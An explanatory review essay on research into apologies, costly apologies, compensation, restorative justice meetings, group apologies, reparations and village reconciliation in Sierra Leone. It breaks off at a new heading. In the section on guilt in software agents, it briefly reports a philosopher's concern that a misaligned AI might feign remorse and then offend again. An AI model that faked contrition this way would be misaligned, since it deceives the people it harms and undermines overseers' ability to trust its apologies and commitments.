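An apology that takes no effort can still be informative if it makes the consequences of offending again worse for the person who apologises. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could work, using a model Ho had developed earlier. Suppose Martin has stolen from Ruth. If he apologises and promises to change, she will treat him as before, but will end the relationship if he steals again. If he says nothing, she will keep him at a distance and expect little of him. Her full cooperation is worth 10 to him and the distant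 relationship is worth 5. If Martin has reformed and has only a 10% chance of stealing again, he can expect 0.9 × 10, or 9, from apologising, which is better than the 5 he gets by keeping quiet. If he hasn't reformed and has a 70% chance of stealing again, he can expect only 0.3 × 10, or 3, and would do better to keep quiet. Ruth can then believe an apology from Martin, because he gains from making one only if he has reformed.

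This works only if Ruth would carry out her threat. Once Martin has apologised, she has good reason to think he has reformed, so if he slips, she may calculate that he deserves another chance. Halperin and colleagues suggest that emotions could keep the threat credible. If a broken promise makes Ruth furious, she won't stop to calculate.

Apologising can also change the person who does it. Lacey and Pickard argue that remorse, apologies and public promises show how much the offender now values the victim, and that saying so can help make it true. Admitting a wrong also usually carries some risk. Once Martin has admitted the theft to Ruth, she can tell the manager what he said.

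### Tests of costly apology

Compensation is a common form of costly apology, but it might work simply because it repays the victim. So Ohtsubo and Watanabe wrote scenarios in which the victim got nothing from the offender's sacrifice, such as cancelling an important meeting to apologise. Readers still found these apologies more sincere than ordinary ones, which repayment can't explain, and a later study found the same in seven countries.

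Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) had 790 Japanese workers read four stories in which someone wronged them. In one, a friend keeps texting the participant at work until the boss catches the participant replying and yells at them. In some versions the friend doesn't know the participant is working, in others the friend knows but puts their own business first, and the rest leave this unclear. The friend then either travels for more than two hours that night to apologise or apologises the next time they meet.

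The costly apology seemed more sincere and brought more forgiveness, whatever the friend had known. Cost had a larger effect on perceived sincerity, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.48, than on forgiveness, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.30. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived sincerity and less than a tenth of the variation in forgiveness. This makes sense if victims mainly use the cost to judge what the offender is thinking. Ruth may be convinced that Martin is sorry and still be angry about what he did.

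In an earlier study, the cost of an apology had made no difference to forgiveness when the harm was clearly unintentional. Ohtsubo and Higuchi expected to find this again but didn't. Their costly apology also came sooner than the ordinary one, so some of its effect may have been due to speed rather than cost.

If the theory is right, offenders should also be more willing to give something up to apologise when the victim is worth more to them. Ohtsubo and Yagi (2015), in *Relationship Value Promotes Costly Apology-Making*, asked 529 Japanese students to imagine that they had let down a real friend, either by failing to turn up or by giving away a secret. The students rated how much the friend helped them towards their goals, such as in studying or job hunting. They then said whether they would cancel a concert, a shift at work or other plans to go and apologise at once. Students who rated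 the friend as more helpful were more willing to do so, even when the researchers controlled for closeness and for how likely the friend was to forgive them. The effect was modest, since all the factors together explained only about 10% of the differences between students. Some of those who imagined giving away a secret wrote that they would first wait to see whether the friend found out.

A second group of 311 students rated whether they would buy the friend lunch or a gift, and whether they would just say "I am sorry". The friend's usefulness predicted their ratings for the lunch and the gift but not for the words. The theory predicts this, because saying sorry takes so little effort that it can be worthwhile even for an offender with little to gain from the relationship.

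The evidence from real offences is weaker. Among 190 people who recalled harming someone, those who had found the victim more useful were more likely to have offered compensation. In a similar study of 224 people, limited to friends and romantic partners, usefulness didn't clearly predict compensation, although people were keener to make up with those they found more useful.

### Guilt in simple software agents

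People often punish themselves when they feel guilty, which at first sight looks like a handicap. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; published in a journal in July 2025) examined whether this tendency could survive among software agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Guilt" here means only that an agent loses points after defecting.

A game lasts ten rounds. In each round, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner a larger benefit, such as 2 points. Some agents always cooperate and some always defect, with no guilt penalty in either case. The others defect in the first round and can then incur a guilt penalty. Some of these switch to cooperation, while others keep defecting. They also differ in whether they take the penalty regardless of their partner or only if their partner takes it too. Agents may lose extra points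 for finding out about their partner. Agents tend to copy the strategies of higher-scoring agents, so successful strategies spread.

The guilty agents that did best in most settings take a guilt penalty only if their partner does too, and then cooperate. Suppose the penalty is g points and checking on the partner takes no points. When two of these agents meet, they gain nothing in the first round, lose g points each, and then gain 1 point in each of the other nine rounds. Each ends up with 9 − g, compared with 0 for two agents that always defect. If one of these guilty agents meets a constant defector, it sees no guilt, so it takes no penalty and keeps defecting, and the defector can't exploit it.

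Conditional guilt therefore has an advantage over constant defection only if g is below 9. But g must also be above 1, the cost of cooperating, because otherwise agents do better by accepting the penalty and continuing to defect. As with a costly apology, the penalty can be too small or too large.

When every agent could meet every other, cooperation peaked at a penalty of about 1. At higher penalties, agents that always cooperated tended to replace the guilty ones because they never incurred the penalty. Defectors then replaced the cooperators. On a grid of 900 agents that interacted only with their four neighbours, conditional guilt dominated at penalties from about 1 to 8, provided that checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly. Cooperative agents formed clusters in which they protected one another from defectors. Agents that felt guilty whatever their partner did died out when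 every agent could meet every other, but some survived in networks.

The model shows how remorse that harms the agent who feels it could last, but it leaves out the hardest part of the puzzle, which is how a victim decides whether to believe an offender. Its agents punish themselves rather than apologise, and none can fake guilt. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the work, questions what would count as a verifiable penalty for an AI. She says that today's chatbots lose practically nothing by apologising, and that a misaligned AI might feign remorse and then offend again.

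### Do apologies cause forgiveness?

For *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans* (2014), McCullough and three colleagues followed 337 people for 21 days after someone they had a relationship with harmed them. When offenders apologised, offered compensation or made similar gestures, victims came to see them as more valuable and less likely to do harm again. These two changes statistically accounted for why victims also forgave faster and became less angry.

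A considerable strength of the study is that it followed real offences as victims got over them. But it did not randomly assign offenders to apologise. Those who apologised were probably better friends with their victims to begin with, and they may have done so because the victim already seemed ready to forgive. The researchers' next step was to run experiments (Medical Xpress, 2014).

Tabak and colleagues had already run a small experiment, published in 2012. They first followed 163 students who had recently been hurt, and again found that victims forgave faster when offenders made conciliatory gestures. In the experiment, 145 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an anonymous partner betrayed them. Students who then received an apology and an offer of money forgave more than those who received a provocative message or were in a control group. In both studies, victims saw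 apologetic offenders as more agreeable, meaning more considerate and fair, which accounted for part of the effect. The experiment shows that an apology combined with an offer of money can cause forgiveness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

*Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* (Forster, Billingsley and colleagues, 2021) varied both the apology and how much victims valued the offender. About 970 people took part online in groups of strangers. Each first shared personal information with one other member in a short conversation, which made them feel much closer. On a combined rating of closeness, liking, similarity and interest in becoming friends, they gave their conversation partner 6.1 on average and the other members 3.5.

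Participants then wrote an essay and received insulting comments on it, either from the person they had just talked to (the high-value offender) or from a member they hadn't talked to (the low-value offender). Some then received an apology with an offer of compensation, while others received neither. Finally, participants reported how much they valued the offender and whether they forgave them.

Receiving an apology raised forgiveness by about 0.55 on the study's scale for low-value offenders and by about 0.25 for high-value ones. The study reports these effects as 0.277 and 0.123, which are half as large because they are distances from the average. Closeness also made less difference after an apology. The study's estimates imply that people who had talked to the offender were more forgiving than those who hadn't by about 0.36 without an apology, but by only about 0.08 with one.

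The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the results are good evidence that the apology and the conversation each increased forgiveness. The finding about closeness is particularly useful because the 16 laboratories that tried to raise people's commitment to a partner had failed. The overlap between the two effects also fits the theory. If an apology works by showing the victim that the relationship is valuable, it should add less when the victim already thinks so. Even after the insult and before any apology, people valued a conversation partner more than they valued a stranger.

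The overlap doesn't prove that the apology and the conversation both worked through relationship value. The conversation made people like their partner more and feel more similar to them. It may also have made the partner seem less likely to insult them again, but the researchers didn't measure this. Or, more simply, people who were already fairly forgiving may have had less room to become more so. Oddly, among people who valued the offender equally after the apology stage, those who had received an apology were slightly less forgiving, so the apology may also have had some other effect that reduced forgiveness.

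Apologies may do more between close friends than they did in this experiment, where everyone had only just met. Forster and colleagues point out that earlier surveys found apologies more effective between people with a long history. Every apology in the experiment included an offer of compensation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of words. It did find some effect on a real choice. Of the 399 people who could choose between the offender and a new partner for further interaction, those who had received an apology had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing the offender.

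A later set of experiments gives the explanation more qualified support. *Perceptions of relationship value and exploitation risk* (Billingsley, Forster and colleagues, 2023) tested conciliatory and hostile messages on 1,019 Americans online, 318 Americans in a laboratory and 186 people online in Japan. Hostile messages made victims less forgiving, and a fall in perceived relationship value helped explain this in all three groups. Changes in relationship value and exploitation risk explained the effect of conciliatory messages only in the large American online group. The other two groups may have been too small to show it, but so far the evidence is stronger on how hostile messages reduce forgiveness than on how conciliatory messages increase it.

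### Where apologies disappoint

People expect more from an apology than it gives them. *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (De Cremer, Pillutla and Folmer, 2011) reports three experiments comparing people who received an apology after a betrayal with people who only imagined receiving one. Those who imagined the apology valued it much more and behaved more trustingly. This is a reason to be cautious about every scenario study, including Ohtsubo's, because participants who imagine being wronged probably overestimate how forgiving an apology would make them.

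In an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers, Halperin and colleagues measured what people did after a real disappointment. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. In 2017, the team identified the most delayed 5% of rides in six large American markets, which generally arrived at least 10 to 15 minutes after the estimated time. An hour after such a ride, customers received one of three kinds of apologetic email, with or without a $5 coupon, or the coupon alone, or nothing. Uber simply acknowledged the delay in one email, admitted fault in another, and promised in the third that it was working on better estimates.

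Customers who received the basic apology with a coupon spent about 1.5% more over the next week than those who received nothing, even after the researchers subtracted the coupon's value. The coupon alone did just as well. Emails without a coupon had no clear effect at first, and after 12 weeks, customers who had received them were spending slightly less than those who had received nothing.

This is limited evidence about whether apologies work. Customers opened only about 30% of the emails, so most never saw the apology. Those who did see it got a weak one, since none of the three messages quoted in the paper contains the word "sorry". The simple averages also make the apology look more effective than the adjusted results do. Over the first week, customers spent $45.75 after an email alone, $45.74 after a coupon alone and $45.42 after nothing. The researchers had to adjust for differences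 between the groups, partly because they had not divided new customers evenly. In an auction-site experiment by Abeler and colleagues, words worked better than money, but those sellers wanted customers to change a bad rating, and the money may have looked like a bribe.

The Uber experiment is more informative about repeated apologies. Some customers had a second or third late ride, and the researchers sent a new apology to only half of them each time. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. After a third late ride, customers who received another apology and coupon took fewer rides and spent less than those who received nothing further.

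Halperin and colleagues explain this as a broken promise. An apology implies that the next ride will be better, so customers judge the company more harshly when it fails again, as the model of free but binding words predicts. This explanation doesn't easily account for why a third apology without a coupon had no significant effect, since it made the same implied promise. Perhaps more customers noticed the emails that offered money.

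Apologies also worked worst after moderately late rides and better after slightly or extremely late ones. The researchers suggest that customers blame an extreme delay on the weather or traffic rather than on the company. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their illustration. If delays at good and bad companies follow bell curves of equal width, as the illustration assumes, a longer delay is always stronger evidence of a bad company.

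Some apologies fail because the audience assumes they are insincere. Szanton and colleagues describe an experiment by Okimoto and colleagues in which people who read that public apologies had become common were more likely to expect an apology and less satisfied when they got one. In another study, people gave slightly negative ratings to even the best public apologies for sexual misconduct. In a third, children aged six and seven accepted a robot's apology more readily than a human's, possibly because they thought the human was only being polite.

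Szanton and colleagues' own studies tested whether action makes an apology more convincing. In the first, 100 Americans read 16 stories about a celebrity, politician or other high-status person who had done something prejudiced, such as a musician who underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. An apology raised ratings of the person's response by 0.87 points on average, and a concrete act of repair, such as paying the lost wages, raised them by 1.30. The apology added about 1.3 points without repair but only about 0.45 with it. The raters were onlookers, however, and a victim might care more about hearing the admission.

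### When an apology lowers the wish for revenge

Most of these studies measured forgiveness in general, of which a weaker wish for revenge is only one part, and few gave victims a chance to retaliate. With that limitation, an apology seems most likely to help under these conditions:

- The victim comes to expect more good and less harm from the offender, as victims did in *Conciliatory gestures promote forgiveness and reduce anger in humans*.
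- The apology costs the offender something, like the two-hour journey in Ohtsubo and Higuchi's story.
- It comes with an offer to make good the harm, as in Tabak and colleagues' experiment.
- The victim doesn't already value the offender highly. Forster and colleagues showed this only for people who had just met.
- The harm wasn't deliberate, and the apology doesn't suggest that it was. *Group Level Effects of Forgiveness* (2014) cites work by Struthers and colleagues in which offenders who explained nothing could receive more forgiveness than those who apologised, perhaps because the apology removed any doubt that they had meant it.
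- The offender has stopped treating the victim badly. Szanton and colleagues cite an economic game by Skarlicki and colleagues in which an apologetic message sent with an unfair offer could provoke retaliation.
- The offender hasn't already apologised for the same thing more than once, as Uber had to the customers whom Halperin and colleagues followed through a third late ride.

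## Compensation, restorative meetings and reparations

Suppose Callum, the teenage son of Ruth's neighbours, steals her £400 bicycle and sells it. Ruth might want him to compensate her, to acknowledge that he wronged her, and to give her some reason to think he won't steal from her again. She can get any one of these without the other two.

If Ruth's insurer sends her £400, she can replace the bicycle, but nobody has admitted anything, and Callum still lives next door and still has his bolt cutters. If he comes round to say that he took it and that it was wrong, she has her acknowledgement, but he may already have spent the money. If he also mentions that he owes more to a dealer, she has good reason to buy a stronger lock. If he moves to another city without admitting anything, she is safe from him but still £400 out of pocket.

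Who pays also matters. Callum could earn the £400 by working weekends and bring it to Ruth himself. She would get the same sum as from the insurer, along with good evidence that he regrets the theft, because he gave up his weekends to repay her. If a court forced him to pay, she would learn much less about his intentions. The insurer's cheque should reduce her ill will towards Callum the least, because it doesn't change how she expects him to behave.

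### Money or an apology

In a field experiment on the German eBay site, an apology persuaded more customers to withdraw a neutral or negative rating than the offer of a small payment did. Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009), in *The Power of Apology*, worked with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month there. At the time, eBay let a buyer and a seller cancel a rating if both agreed. The firm emailed all 632 customers who left a neutral or negative rating over about six months and asked them to withdraw it. The researchers randomly assigned each customer an email that also contained an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. The average purchase was about €23.

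Of the customers who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. Among customers offered money, each extra euro they had spent lowered the chance of withdrawal by about half a percentage point. This makes sense, because a fixed payment covers a smaller share of a more expensive purchase. The price made no clear difference among customers who received the apology, but they were only about a fifth of the total, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

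No customers received the request on its own, so the experiment can't show whether the money persuaded anyone or even put some people off. Nobody received both an apology and money. The apology was also partly an excuse. To avoid admitting fault, the firm explained in the email quoted in the paper that the manufacturer had delivered the wrong goods and that it had no direct influence on the delay. Some customers may therefore have excused the firm as blameless rather than forgiven it. Customers could also withdraw the rating and never buy from the firm again.

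Halperin and colleagues found roughly the opposite at Uber, where the coupon came without conditions. The eBay customers may therefore have objected to the condition rather than to the money.

How much people want compensation may also depend on how easily they and the offender could part. If Ruth and Callum will be neighbours for 20 years, he has a lot to lose by lying to her, so she can put some trust in a bare "sorry". If he could leave next month, he would lose little by lying, and she should want a bigger sacrifice from him. In *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, Komiya, Ozono and colleagues (2020) used this reasoning to predict that apologies would work better in Japan and compensation better in the United States, because Americans move more often. Almost half of Americans moved house between 1995 and 2000, compared with 28% of Japanese people.

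In their first study, 50 Japanese and 51 American students imagined that a friend had caused them trouble, for instance by accidentally staining a book the friend had borrowed. They rated how much they would want to stay friends if the friend did nothing, only apologised, only replaced the book, or did both. The table shows how much each response raised their ratings compared with doing nothing, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary).

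| The friend's response | Japanese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 2.64 | 1.69 |
| Replacement | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Both | 5.46 | 3.08 |

The apology clearly had a larger effect on the Japanese students, but the difference between the two groups' responses to a replacement was only marginally significant. These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, probably because each student compared all four responses side by side. In both countries, the friend did best by both apologising and replacing the book.

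Japanese and American students differ in many ways besides how often people around them move. Komiya and colleagues therefore compared frequent movers with non-movers within each country, and then varied how often partners changed in an economic game. Compensation again worked better when people were more mobile. The effect of the apology did not differ significantly between movers and non-movers, and the game only partly supported the hypothesis. So there is reasonable evidence that people who can easily leave a relationship care more about compensation, but much less evidence that settled people are satisfied with an apology alone.

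### Meetings between victims and offenders

Callum could offer Ruth money, an admission and some reassurance in a single meeting. In a restorative justice conference, a trained facilitator brings an offender and a victim together, usually with relatives or friends, to decide how the offender should repair the harm. Ruth and Callum might sit in a circle at a police station with his mother and one of Ruth's friends. Callum would first describe what he did. Ruth and the others would then explain how the theft had affected them, and Ruth could ask why he chose her bicycle. Finally, they would all discuss what he should do about it, and he would sign an agreement.

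*Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten randomised trials of such meetings in Australia, Britain and the United States. The trials involved 1,879 offenders, and researchers interviewed 734 victims. In four of the trials, the interviewers asked victims about revenge. *Effects of face-to-face restorative justice on victims of crime* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues, 2005) describes these four trials. Two took place in Canberra, where young offenders who admitted a violent or property crime either went to court or attended a meeting instead. The other two took place in London, where adults had pleaded guilty to robbery or burglary. All of them went on to sentencing, but half were assigned to meet their victims first.

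Researchers asked victims in Canberra whether they would harm the offender themselves if they had the chance, and victims in London whether they wished they could physically retaliate. The first figure in each pair below is for victims whose cases the researchers assigned to a meeting, and the second is for the rest.

| Trial | Victims interviewed | Wanted to harm the offender | Received an apology that seemed sincere |
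|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, violence | 45 / 36 | 9% / 45% | 58% / 11% |
| Canberra, property | 71 / 80 | 6% / 9% | 55% / 10% |
| London, robbery | 34 / 35 | 3% / 14% | 79% / 11% |
| London, burglary | 70 / 76 | 0% / 5% | 57% / 7% |

In every trial, fewer victims in the meeting group wanted to harm the offender. But the difference was large only in the Canberra violence trial, where about 4 of 45 victims in the meeting group wanted to, compared with 16 of 36 in the other group. In the London robbery trial, it was roughly one person compared with five. Few victims of property crime wanted to hurt anyone, with or without a meeting, so a meeting could hardly reduce the number.

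The meetings brought victims far more apologies but little money. In Canberra, almost 90% of victims wanted an apology, and 72% of the meeting group received one, compared with 19% of the court group. Among victims who wanted money, 16% of the meeting group got any, compared with 12% of the court group, although some accepted work or other help instead. Victims in the meeting group also felt safer. 5% expected the offender to repeat the offence against them, compared with 18% of the court group. This is roughly what we would expect if the wish for revenge depends on how likely the offender seems to do more harm. The trials don't show whether the apology, the greater sense of safety or something else about the meeting was responsible.

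Victims may feel safer than they are. Over two years, the meetings reduced repeat offending by about 0.16 standard deviations, which Strang and colleagues call modest, and in one of the ten trials the meetings seem to have increased it. Victims' fears fell much more. But the two changes aren't directly comparable, because repeat offending includes crimes against anyone, and an offender could become less likely to rob one particular person while still robbing others. The victims seem to have understood this. In Canberra, 35% of those in the meeting group still expected the offender to do the same to someone else, compared with 55% in the court group.

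#### Who agrees to meet

All these results concern offenders who had admitted the crime, and mostly victims who were willing to face them. *Victim Evaluations of Face-to-Face Restorative Justice Conferences* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2006) reports how many people agreed to meet in each trial. In Canberra, every offender agreed, probably because a meeting would spare them prosecution. Among victims there, 92% of those harmed by violence and 84% of those harmed by property crime agreed. Police had asked them when a meeting would suit them, rather than whether they wanted one.

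Agreement was lower in England. In the London trials, about 80% of offenders agreed to meet, and 59% of burglary victims and 52% of robbery victims then agreed too, so fewer than half of the eligible cases entered either trial. In the Thames Valley, only 36% of victims agreed to meet violent offenders who were in prison. Rates in other British programmes had been as low as 15%, and the researchers credit their higher rates to officers who visited victims in person and explained everything carefully. Victims seemed more willing to meet young offenders than adults. The Canberra and English trials excluded domestic violence and sexual offences.

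Victims who refuse a meeting may be the most frightened or the most vengeful, or may have lost interest in the crime. The trials can't measure how a meeting would affect them. Strang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to cases in which both sides consent, and say it is arguably unethical to hold a meeting without consent.

The evidence has weaknesses even for people who agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned cases rather than victims, so the 2013 review treats comparisons between victims as only quasi-experimental. The people who designed the trials also interviewed the victims about revenge, knowing who had been to a meeting. In London, they didn't interview the few victims (fewer than 5%) who withdrew after the random draw, because police preferred to leave them alone. Sherman and colleagues say these victims were typically quite distraught. Leaving them out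 could matter in trials where the groups differed by only four people.

The London trials randomly assigned only cases in which both sides had already agreed to meet, so willingness to meet can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. In Canberra, the police approached victims after assignment, but very few declined.

#### Fear and trauma symptoms

Sherman and colleagues predicted that victims would feel better after meeting the offender, partly because of how therapists treat trauma. In one treatment, rape victims record an account of the attack and listen to it repeatedly in a safe place until it frightens them less. A meeting likewise exposes victims to something they fear in a place where it can't hurt them. Victims also often suspect that they somehow brought the crime on themselves. They nearly always ask the offender "why me?", and the offender usually answers that there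 was no particular reason.

The evidence on trauma is encouraging but weak. In the London trials, victims in the meeting group had fewer symptoms on a standard questionnaire, by 0.31 standard deviations soon after their case ended and 0.34 six months later. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, and nobody had measured the victims' symptoms before the trial. Contrary to the prediction about self-blame, victims in the meeting groups blamed themselves about as much as the others did.

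The 2006 paper gives more dramatic figures for 210 victims who had attended a meeting. In Northumbria, for example, 87% of those who met a young offender said they had been angry beforehand, and 17% said they still were afterwards. But there was no comparison group for these victims, and they were recalling their earlier feelings after the meeting. Someone who leaves feeling relieved may well exaggerate how angry they were before.

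In one of the paper's cases, three schoolgirls had attacked another girl so badly that the hospital feared permanent damage to her spine, and she had been too frightened to go back to school. When they met her and saw what they had done, they apologised again and again. She told them, "I want to believe you but I'm scared to." She returned to school straight after the meeting and said she was no longer afraid, although the girls never attended the counselling and anger management classes they had agreed to. Seeing their remorse may have reassured her more than their promises did, though nothing she learned would have protected her if they had been pretending. In the London and Canberra trials, offenders kept about three quarters of their promises.

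Lacey and Pickard suggest another approach for victims who don't want a meeting. Courts and prisons would hold offenders responsible without hostility and, as far as possible, choose penalties that repair the harm and make new offences less likely. On this view, the law can forgive Callum without speaking for Ruth. This might give him a fairer chance of returning to ordinary life and make him a safer neighbour for her. But he wouldn't have to face her, so the approach would affect her grievance only indirectly.

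### Apologies from groups

When a government or a company apologises to a whole group, the speaker may have done nothing wrong, and many listeners may not have suffered directly. Such apologies are often more thorough than personal ones. Blatz, Day and Schryer (2014) observe that they tend to contain many or all of the elements of a full apology, probably because they are formal and usually concern very severe harms. People nevertheless forgive groups less reliably than they forgive individuals.

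In 2008, Philpot and Hornsey ran the first systematic experiments on group apologies. Participants read about five wrongs that another group had done to their own. In one, Australian participants read that a pharmaceutical company's unethical conduct had harmed Australians. The offending group either apologised or made no comment. Participants were more satisfied when the group apologised and thought it more remorseful, but they were no more forgiving.

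Brown, Wohl and Exline had more success in the same year. They told Canadians that the United States Air Force had accidentally killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan. Some then read an apology from the US Defense Secretary, and others read only that the United States would cooperate with the investigation. The apology reduced participants' wish to take revenge on Americans or avoid them.

Leonard, Mackie and Smith (2011), in *Emotional responses to intergroup apology mediate intergroup forgiveness and retribution*, studied how an apology leads to a change in attitude. They told 95 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that some of their professors had published a letter calling students spoiled, immature and unintelligent. Some participants then read that students had strongly rejected the letter, and others that students had largely ignored it. Finally, participants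 read that the professors either had or had not apologised. Before and after this news, they rated their emotions, whether the professors deserved a fine or other penalty, and whether students should forgive them.

The apology reduced students' wish to penalise the professors, regardless of how other students had responded to the letter. It also increased forgiveness, but this effect was much clearer when other students had objected. The two effects seemed to depend on different emotions. Students who became less angry wanted less punishment, while those who kept their respect for the professors were more forgiving. These emotions explained only part of each effect, and because the researchers did not vary them directly, wanting less punishment or being more forgiving could have changed the students' emotions, rather than the reverse.

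Much of the difference in the wish to punish came from students who became harsher when told there was no apology. Leonard and colleagues acknowledge that "have not apologized" could sound like a refusal, which adds a second insult. So the experiment may show the harm of withholding an apology as much as the benefit of giving one. The questions about fines are also more about punishment than revenge.

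Leonard and colleagues' results may differ from Philpot and Hornsey's because students see their professors every week and depend on them for teaching and grades, whereas most Australians have no relationship with a particular drug company and little to gain by repairing one. If forgiveness depends on relationship value, an apology from a professor should achieve more. Another possible explanation is that the insult was far milder than the wrongs for which governments usually apologise. Leonard and colleagues tested neither explanation, and their study of one mild offence against 95 students can't show that state apologies end serious grievances.

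### Reparations

Reparations are compensation, acknowledgement or restored rights that a state or institution gives to people it wronged or failed to protect. As with Ruth's bicycle, people can receive one of these long before another. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis to study the disease. In 1974 the government agreed to pay $10 million to settle a lawsuit, but it didn't apologise until 1997, when President Clinton did so on its behalf.

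In *Faith in the Just Behavior of the Government*, Steele and Blatz used excerpts from that apology in an experiment with 145 people. Earlier studies had found inconsistent effects on forgiveness, so they also examined whether an apology makes a government seem remorseful, increases trust and strengthens people's faith that society follows norms of justice. These aims are worthwhile even without forgiveness. Someone might become more confident that the government will treat patients properly in future and still refuse to forgive it for Tuskegee.

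Official apologies can also affect the group that did the wrong. In a review of research, Paez (2010) concludes that they intensify collective shame and guilt and increase support for reparation, beyond the effect of reminding people of past misdeeds. An apology might therefore help victims get compensation later even if it does little for their feelings at the time. Paez also reports less prejudice and better contact between groups, but only a limited improvement in the general social climate.

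A study of a reparations programme needs to measure victims' finances, their trust in the state and their desire for revenge separately. Suppose a state pays a family whose farm a militia burned down. The payment should raise the family's income or savings, and they may use it to rebuild the farm or keep a child in school. They may also trust the state more, but neither change would show that they want less revenge on the militiaman who lit the fire. He has paid nothing and admitted nothing, so the state's payment affects their grievance against him much as an insurance payout would. The payment could do more if the family blamed the state for failing to protect them, because it would then come from a party they hold responsible.

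Researchers would therefore have to ask separately about ill will towards the state and towards the individual offender. They would also need a comparison group, since ill will tends to fade with time anyway. When a state pays people in stages, those still waiting can serve as that group, as long as officials haven't paid the angriest or neediest first. A payment that requires people to drop their legal claims may also have quite different effects from one without conditions, just as the eBay firm's offer differed from Uber's coupon.

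### Village reconciliation in Sierra Leone

The best experiment on repair after mass violence took place in Sierra Leone and tested acknowledgement without payment. The country's civil war (1991–2002) killed more than 50,000 people, and people often attacked others from their own villages. The national truth commission reached few people in the countryside, so a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("Family Talk" in Krio) began to arrange reconciliation in groups of up to ten neighbouring villages.

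Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, studied this programme by randomly choosing 50 of 100 village groups to take part. They surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages, two from each group. According to J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, the programme began with months of meetings, training in mediation and visits to victims and perpetrators. Then, at a two-day bonfire ceremony with prayers and dancing, victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody faced prosecution for what they admitted or received money for taking part. Afterwards, each village got a "peace tree" where people could settle disputes, and some got a communal farm.

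#### Forgiveness and social ties

*Can the Wounds of War be Healed* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, measured forgiveness by asking people who had been hurt in the war up to 12 questions about the person responsible, including whether they spent time thinking about ways to get revenge. The programme raised the forgiveness score by 0.277. The researchers compare this with the gap before the programme, when people who had lost a family member scored 0.920 lower than people who had suffered less extreme harm. The programme's effect was 30% of that gap. J-PAL also reports the 30% figure, which does not mean that 30% of victims forgave or that resentment fell by 30%.

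Only about 40% of the people surveyed in the programme villages had attended the bonfire. The result is therefore an average that includes many people who did not attend, although they may have heard about the confessions from relatives or neighbours.

Social ties improved too. J-PAL reports that trust in former fighters rose by 22%, although the increase was 9% in the 2015 version. Trust in the community generally did not change significantly. Social networks were about 11% stronger in the programme villages, measured by how often people were named as friends or as someone to ask for help. In the other villages, each person was named two or three times on each question, so the difference is roughly one extra mention for every three to five people. Membership of parent–teacher associations was 32% higher, and people contributed more to shared facilities such as health clinics.

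People might have said they had forgiven because they thought the interviewers wanted to hear it. The researchers reduced this risk by using interviewers who had no connection to Fambul Tok and waiting at least nine months after the ceremonies. The greater involvement in village life also makes it less likely that the programme changed only what people said, though some of that involvement may have come from the farms and women's groups that Fambul Tok set up.

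The survey also asked whether people who did bad things in the war would do them again, and whether rebels who had been drugged and under orders were responsible for what they did. Answers to these questions did not change significantly. So villagers became more forgiving without starting to excuse the fighters, as the philosophical definition of forgiveness requires. The answers about reoffending fit less well with the view that people forgive when an offender seems less likely to do more harm. Perhaps villagers came to value their neighbours more while judging them just as dangerous. But the question was about wartime offenders in general, and a villager might have expected most of them to reoffend but not the man who had just asked her forgiveness.

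#### The cost to mental health

The programme also made people's mental health worse. In the programme villages, 11% of people showed signs of clinical post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 8% elsewhere. Depression was 47% more common and anxiety 37% more common. In the villages that the researchers surveyed twice, both the benefits and the harm were still present 31 months after the ceremonies.

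This is strong evidence against the idea that people have to heal psychologically before they can forgive or rebuild a community. Cilliers and colleagues suggest that the ceremonies brought back painful memories without giving people time to get used to them. They cite research in which a single session of talking through a trauma did not help patients and sometimes made them worse. Staff of South Africa's truth commission also developed symptoms of traumatic stress from hearing testimony. Measuring only forgiveness and social ties would have made the programme look like a success and hidden the psychological harm to some villagers.

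The London meetings seemed to reduce trauma symptoms, which suggests that facing an offender does not always do damage. Victims in London chose to attend and spoke in private about one recent crime, with a facilitator who had visited them beforehand. In Sierra Leone, people sat among their neighbours and heard accounts of killings, rapes and amputations from about a decade earlier, and the survey also covered people who had stayed away. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. The London finding is also much less certain, because the trial was smaller and took no measurements before the meetings.

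Cilliers and colleagues recommend redesigning such programmes to keep the social benefits and reduce the psychological harm. Programmes could, for example, give victims several private sessions before and after the ceremony, which would be closer to the treatments that help people with trauma. This would also be much more expensive, since the bonfire ceremonies cost only $150 to $200 each.

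## Repair between unequal parties and while the harm continues

In much of the research on repair, the harm is over and the victim can leave. The victims who met their robbers in London did not have to work with them the next day, and Uber's delayed customers could have called another taxi. Many victims are in a worse position. A woman may forgive her husband, only for him to do the same thing again a few days later. An employee may need a good reference from the manager who humiliates her.

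Suppose Martin becomes Ruth's manager. He writes her appraisals, chooses her projects and still presents her analyses as his own. Ruth has stopped complaining. She greets him warmly, laughs at his jokes and tells a colleague she has put it behind her. She may have forgiven him, or she may have decided a quarrel is too risky.

### Forgiveness or submission

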